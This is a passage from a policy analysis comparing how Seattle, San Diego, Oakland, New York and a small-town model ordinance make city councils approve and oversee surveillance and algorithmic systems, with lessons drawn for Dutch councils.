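Seattle's law applies to technology, with or without AI, whose main purpose is to observe or analyse identifiable people in a way likely to raise concerns about civil liberties or equality. The council has voted on number-plate readers for parking enforcement, the local counterpart of the Dutch scan car, and on a spotting scope that the city's electricity company uses to read meters from a distance.

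The law exempts many systems that this definition might seem to include, including body-worn cameras, cameras in police vehicles, everyday office technology, and technology that collects data people knowingly and voluntarily provide. A model like Amsterdam's Smart Check analyses identifiable people, but mostly uses information from benefit applications. Seattle's IT department could argue that applicants provide this voluntarily, although someone who needs the money has little choice. If that argument were accepted, a welfare-fraud model would not need the council's approval, even though a pair of binoculars could.

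Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) covers 104 technologies and projects that staff screened between April and June. Only one, a set of drones for the fire department, needed a new impact report. Another 13 counted as surveillance technology but fell under an earlier approval or an exemption. The other 90 did not meet the definition, including an AI translation app for conversations with people who speak little English. Excluding the app is probably right for a surveillance law, but a mistranslation can still affect what help somebody gets.

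### Seattle: 28 reviews and no refusals

When the law took effect, Seattle listed 28 technologies already in use that the council had to review. The council approved the first two in September 2019, according to a report filed with the Seattle City Clerk. It finished the list in 2024, seven years after the law took effect. Because the city already had these tools, the wait delayed the council's decisions more than it delayed the departments' work.

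An individual review takes much less time. The dates in the City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* and the screening report give a rough estimate of how long.

| Technology | First public meeting | Council vote | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden audio recorders | June 2021 | May 2022 | 11 months |
| Six police tools, including phone extraction | April 2022 | February 2023 | 10 months |
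| Phone for hostage negotiations | April 2023 | April 2024 | 12 months |
| Street cameras and crime centre | February 2024 | October 2024 | 8 months |

These times leave out the writing of the impact report, so a department that wants something new should expect to wait about a year.

Seattle's council refused none of the 28 technologies. It approved the six police tools unanimously at a single meeting. *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (Oron, 2023) reported that the lack of oversight frustrated community members. The only proposal that clearly failed was a plan for microphones that detect gunshots, which the mayor dropped in May 2024, after the public comment period but before a council vote. The mayor may have expected to lose the vote, or may have had other reasons.

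In September 2024, the IT department removed 16 technologies from the list, leaving 12. It said that the city had retired some of them and that it had reapplied its criteria. The Seattle Office of City Auditor then stopped its yearly checks on several tools used by the fire department and the electricity company, and closed its open recommendations about them. A yearly report on a device that measures electric current matters to few residents. But the IT department ended supervision that had begun with a council vote, and it could one day use the same reasoning to remove a more important technology from the list.

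In its *2025 Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report* (2025), Seattle Information Technology wrote that departments were struggling to collect data on how the technologies affect different groups, because they lacked staff and the tools often weren't designed to record it. Seattle Information Technology wants clearer exemptions and a wider sharing of the compliance work, which it thinks falls too heavily on one department under the present law. The missing data are a serious problem for the council too, because it is supposed to learn from the yearly report whether the technology harms some groups more than others.

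### What happened to the cameras after the vote

If a department wants to change what the council approved, it must return for another vote. By September 2025, the council had voted on five such changes and passed them all. But the working group does not have to assess changes, even large ones.

The crime centre opened on 20 May 2025. On 9 September, the council voted 7 to 2 to put cameras in more neighbourhoods and connect the city's traffic cameras to the centre. The council had approved the pilot on condition that it be evaluated (Seattle City Council, *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills*, 2025), but the IT department did not expect a full year of data until 2026. The Office for Civil Rights and the Community Police Commission had raised concerns. The council passed one of five proposed amendments, allowing a 60-day pause if there is evidence that the data could be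 used for civil immigration enforcement (West Seattle Blog, *City Council votes to expand surveillance-camera network for SPD's Real-Time Crime Center*, 2025).

The advisory working group was also concerned about the system's AI, and in 2024 it called the possible use of software that recognises objects and clothing a "slippery slope", The Urbanist reported. Two years later, auditors from New York University's Policing Project examined the centre. The police may not use facial recognition, but their software can search for vehicles, handbags and the colour of someone's clothes. Barnett (2026), in *Long-Awaited Report Recommends Limits on Real Time Crime Center*, reports that a test search for a person in a grey shirt and grey trousers returned a pigeon.

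The auditors found that the police had no formal written policies on matters such as how long to keep data and when officers may use the centre. They made 19 recommendations, including that officers get a judge's warrant before searching old footage to trace someone's movements and that the city fix the problem of AI searches that leave no log, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NYU audit urges warrants for Seattle police surveillance video* (2026). A council that approves such a system should at least require a log, because without one nobody can later check whom the police looked for.

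Sundberg (2026) reported in *Recent SPD Surveillance Audits Highlight Overreach, Vulnerabilities* that two reports by the city's auditor and inspector general had already found that the centre was streaming traffic cameras without authorisation and that federal agencies had access to traffic-camera data. The ordinance requires the auditor to check approved technologies used outside the police every year, so the council's vote did bring some later scrutiny.

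Mayor Katie Wilson had paused most of the expansion in March 2026 and asked for the Policing Project's audit. She let the expansion go ahead on 10 November, the day after the audit appeared, and the city will work through the recommendations over the next several months (KIRO 7, *Mayor Wilson moves forward with turning on Seattle police cameras*, 2026). The ordinance required votes, but it did not stop the council from approving more cameras before the evaluation, or the mayor from resuming the expansion before the city had carried out the recommendations.

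### Why San Diego amended its law

San Diego adopted its ordinance because the police had used footage from streetlight cameras in investigations without the public's knowledge. The council had spent $30 million on the streetlights in 2016, and they were supposed to save energy and count traffic. After protests, the mayor had the cameras switched off.

San Diego's new law, known as TRUST, gave departments one year to list their surveillance technology, hold community meetings and get approval for whatever they wanted to keep. They found more than 300 technologies, according to a staff report cited by StateScoop. To finish in a year, the volunteer Privacy Advisory Board and the council would have had to review about six a week. Seattle had averaged four a year, and at that pace San Diego would have needed 75 years.

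In 2023 the council extended the deadline by three years, to September 2026. The coalition that had helped write the law proposed the extension, and the mayor accepted it after the coalition criticised his own plan (KPBS, 2023). By 2024 the city had reviewed only a few of the technologies on the list, which ranged from drones to internet search engines, according to the Times of San Diego.

In early 2024, the council also narrowed the law. It exempted three things from the board's review: security cameras at public facilities, a police database that the federal border agency can also use, and the work of city staff on federal task forces (Courthouse News). The city said staff needed clear directions and had to be able to continue necessary operations. A member of the coalition told Government Technology that his group called the proposal "a wrecking ball to the ordinance".

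The city was right that the original scope was unworkable, since no council needs to hold a community meeting about a search engine. In *Amendments to the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology Ordinance*, the board's own leaders, Anyanetu and Parsi (2023), appreciated the intention to make the law clearer and fit it better to the city's purchasing. But workload is a poor reason to exempt a police database shared with a federal agency, because it is a single system and among those residents are most likely to disagree about. The council could have exempted the office software while keeping the database in scope.

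San Diego also shows that a council can change its mind. In June 2026, a majority of the council voted to continue the city's contract for Flock number-plate cameras. On 16 November, the council voted 7 to 0 to end it, according to *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (PANA, 2026), a local broadcaster's report reposted by an advocacy group. *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026) links the reversal to growing concerns about privacy and abuse by the police. The mayor can veto such a decision, as Bowen pointed out in October in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock* (2026).

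It is hard to tell how much the ordinance contributed. A council can usually end a contract without a special law, and organised residents applied much of the pressure here. But the coalition that worked on the ordinance also campaigned against the cameras, and a public vote on the technology gave it a decision to try to influence.

### Oakland's queue

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission has nine unpaid seats, and its agendas suggest that it has trouble keeping up. A proposed policy for police safety cameras was on the agenda in May 2025 and again in September, when the agenda also listed four annual police reports (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, *Privacy Advisory Commission Agenda Packet*, 2025). One of these, the 2024 report on a system for searching police records, was in the November packet again. The 2024 report on gunshot detectors was in the February 2026 packet, more than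 a year after the period it covered (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda Packet*, 2026). The council receives such reports only after the commission has reviewed them, so it may not learn of a problem until the following year is over.

Some reports get little attention. The June 2026 minutes in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Agenda* (2026) show that the five members present accepted a report on police requests for footage from illegal-dumping cameras without discussing it. There may have been nothing to discuss, and the members did discuss the report on number-plate readers the same evening.

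Joe DeVries, a deputy city administrator, told Government Technology that filling in the forms was a "learning experience for every staff member that goes through it". If so, the law also improves some systems before any elected politician sees them, and a count of refusals would not measure that improvement.

### New York: a task force, a list and a new office

New York's council began by seeking advice, through a 2018 law that created a task force to recommend how the city should handle automated decisions. Task force members complained in 2019 that the city had not given them a list of the systems its agencies used, or enough detail to study particular ones. The task force could recommend general principles, but it could not make an agency explain a system. A Dutch council without an overview of the systems in use is in much the same position, except that the law requires its executive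 to give it the information it needs.

The council then required each agency, under Local Law 35, to list the algorithmic tools it used in the past year that affect people's rights or services, with each tool's purpose, data, supplier and starting date. This definition, as summarised by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, would include a welfare-fraud model that Seattle's ordinance might miss. But agencies don't have to report a tool until the end of the year in which they used it, when it may have been making recommendations for months.

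In February 2023, the New York State Comptroller concluded in an audit that New York City had no effective framework for governing AI. The audit found that agencies had to report some tools, but the city had few rules for how they should use them. The council could see from a list which tools existed, but nobody had the job of judging them.

The fourth yearly report, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *LL35 Report 2025* (2026), lists more tools, from more agencies, than any earlier one. The increase may reflect better reporting, greater use of AI or both.

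In November 2025, the New York City Council unanimously passed three bills known as the GUARD Act. City & State NY (2025) called them at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's algorithms. The first bill creates an independent office to audit and monitor agencies' AI tools and investigate complaints. The second sets common standards for fairness tests, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation. The third requires the office to publish a list of the systems it has assessed before use (New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office, Other AI Initiatives* (2025)). The council followed with *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

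It is too early to judge the office by its results. The council said yearly reporting would become part of the office's work, but the city's technology office still produced the March 2026 report. The most useful sign of progress would be the list of assessed systems, particularly if it showed that the office had stopped or changed any.

Under New York's arrangement, specialists do the detailed review, and they can examine far more systems than councillors can. But they will also face choices that belong to the council, such as which group should bear more of a system's errors. The office could refer those choices to the council, but the council's summary of the laws includes no such step.

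### A model ordinance for small towns

A small town cannot set up an office like New York's. Cottage City, Maryland, has fewer than two thousand residents, and its council received a *Model Municipal Ordinance* only a few pages long. It is unclear whether the town adopted it. The text applies to nearly all AI that the municipality buys, builds or uses. It requires the municipality to publish a list of systems and update it at least once a year, and it requires a person to review the output before it affects a decision. It also lets residents ask the town manager or another official to reconsider a decision they think AI influenced.

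The model ordinance leaves the council little to do after adopting it. It prohibits four uses unless the council authorises them publicly:

- fully automated final decisions about residents
- continuous real-time facial recognition in public places
- systems known to discriminate or produce unlawful bias
- undisclosed AI in contacts with residents

Everything else can go ahead without a vote. A model that scores residents for investigation would need no approval if an official looks at the file afterwards, as Rotterdam's officials did. The wording is also flawed because, read literally, it would let the council authorise a system known to discriminate, which other laws would generally forbid. The text contains no sanctions and requires no report to the council, although "the municipality" must review its AI policy every year.

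| | What it covers | Who decides before use | What the council gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | Technology for watching people | The council | Impact report, yearly reviews |
| New York | Tools that affect rights or services | Agencies, with checks by the new office | Yearly list, published assessments |
| Model ordinance | Nearly all AI | Officials, except for four uses | A public list |

For a small town, the model is a reasonable start because it costs little and forces officials to find out what they use. A council could improve it by also requiring a vote on any system that ranks or selects residents for investigation or enforcement.

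### Do councils gain from having to say yes?

The best-supported claim about these laws is that they give councils information. San Diego's law made departments count their surveillance technologies, and the city learned that it had more than 300. Seattle councillors had a written warning from the advisory group before they voted on the cameras. Most Dutch councils have nothing comparable.

There is less evidence that approval laws give councils leverage. Seattle's council obtained a pause clause and San Diego's voted to remove its cameras, but neither needed an approval law to do so. Seattle's council has not refused any technology, which fits the fear that approval becomes routine, especially since it expanded the cameras before the evaluation. This is not proof, because departments may drop or soften proposals they expect the council to reject. To find out, researchers would have to compare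 the first drafts of impact reports with the versions the council approved.

Approval also takes time. The worst delays came from long lists of existing tools, many of them trivial. A council would avoid most of that backlog if it required a vote only on systems that select, score or make decisions about people. None of the three cities has a clear case of a council blocking a system that would have helped residents, though Dutch officials who want to keep politicians at a distance might have expected one.

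Some systems avoid council approval because they fall outside the definition of a covered technology. In the known cases, departments did not have to hide anything, because San Diego's council wrote exemptions, Seattle's IT department shortened the list of covered technologies, and new AI functions were added through camera software. Deliberate evasion may also occur, but it would be hard to find. A council can close part of this gap by requiring a new vote on every added AI function, with fresh advice from the people who assessed the original system.

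A Dutch council could probably not copy the American rule exactly, because Dutch municipal law gives the executive the power to decide on contracts. It could come close by reserving the money in the budget and releasing it only after a vote. For an expansion, it could make the release depend on the pilot's evaluation. That condition would have kept Seattle's council from voting on more cameras after less than four months.
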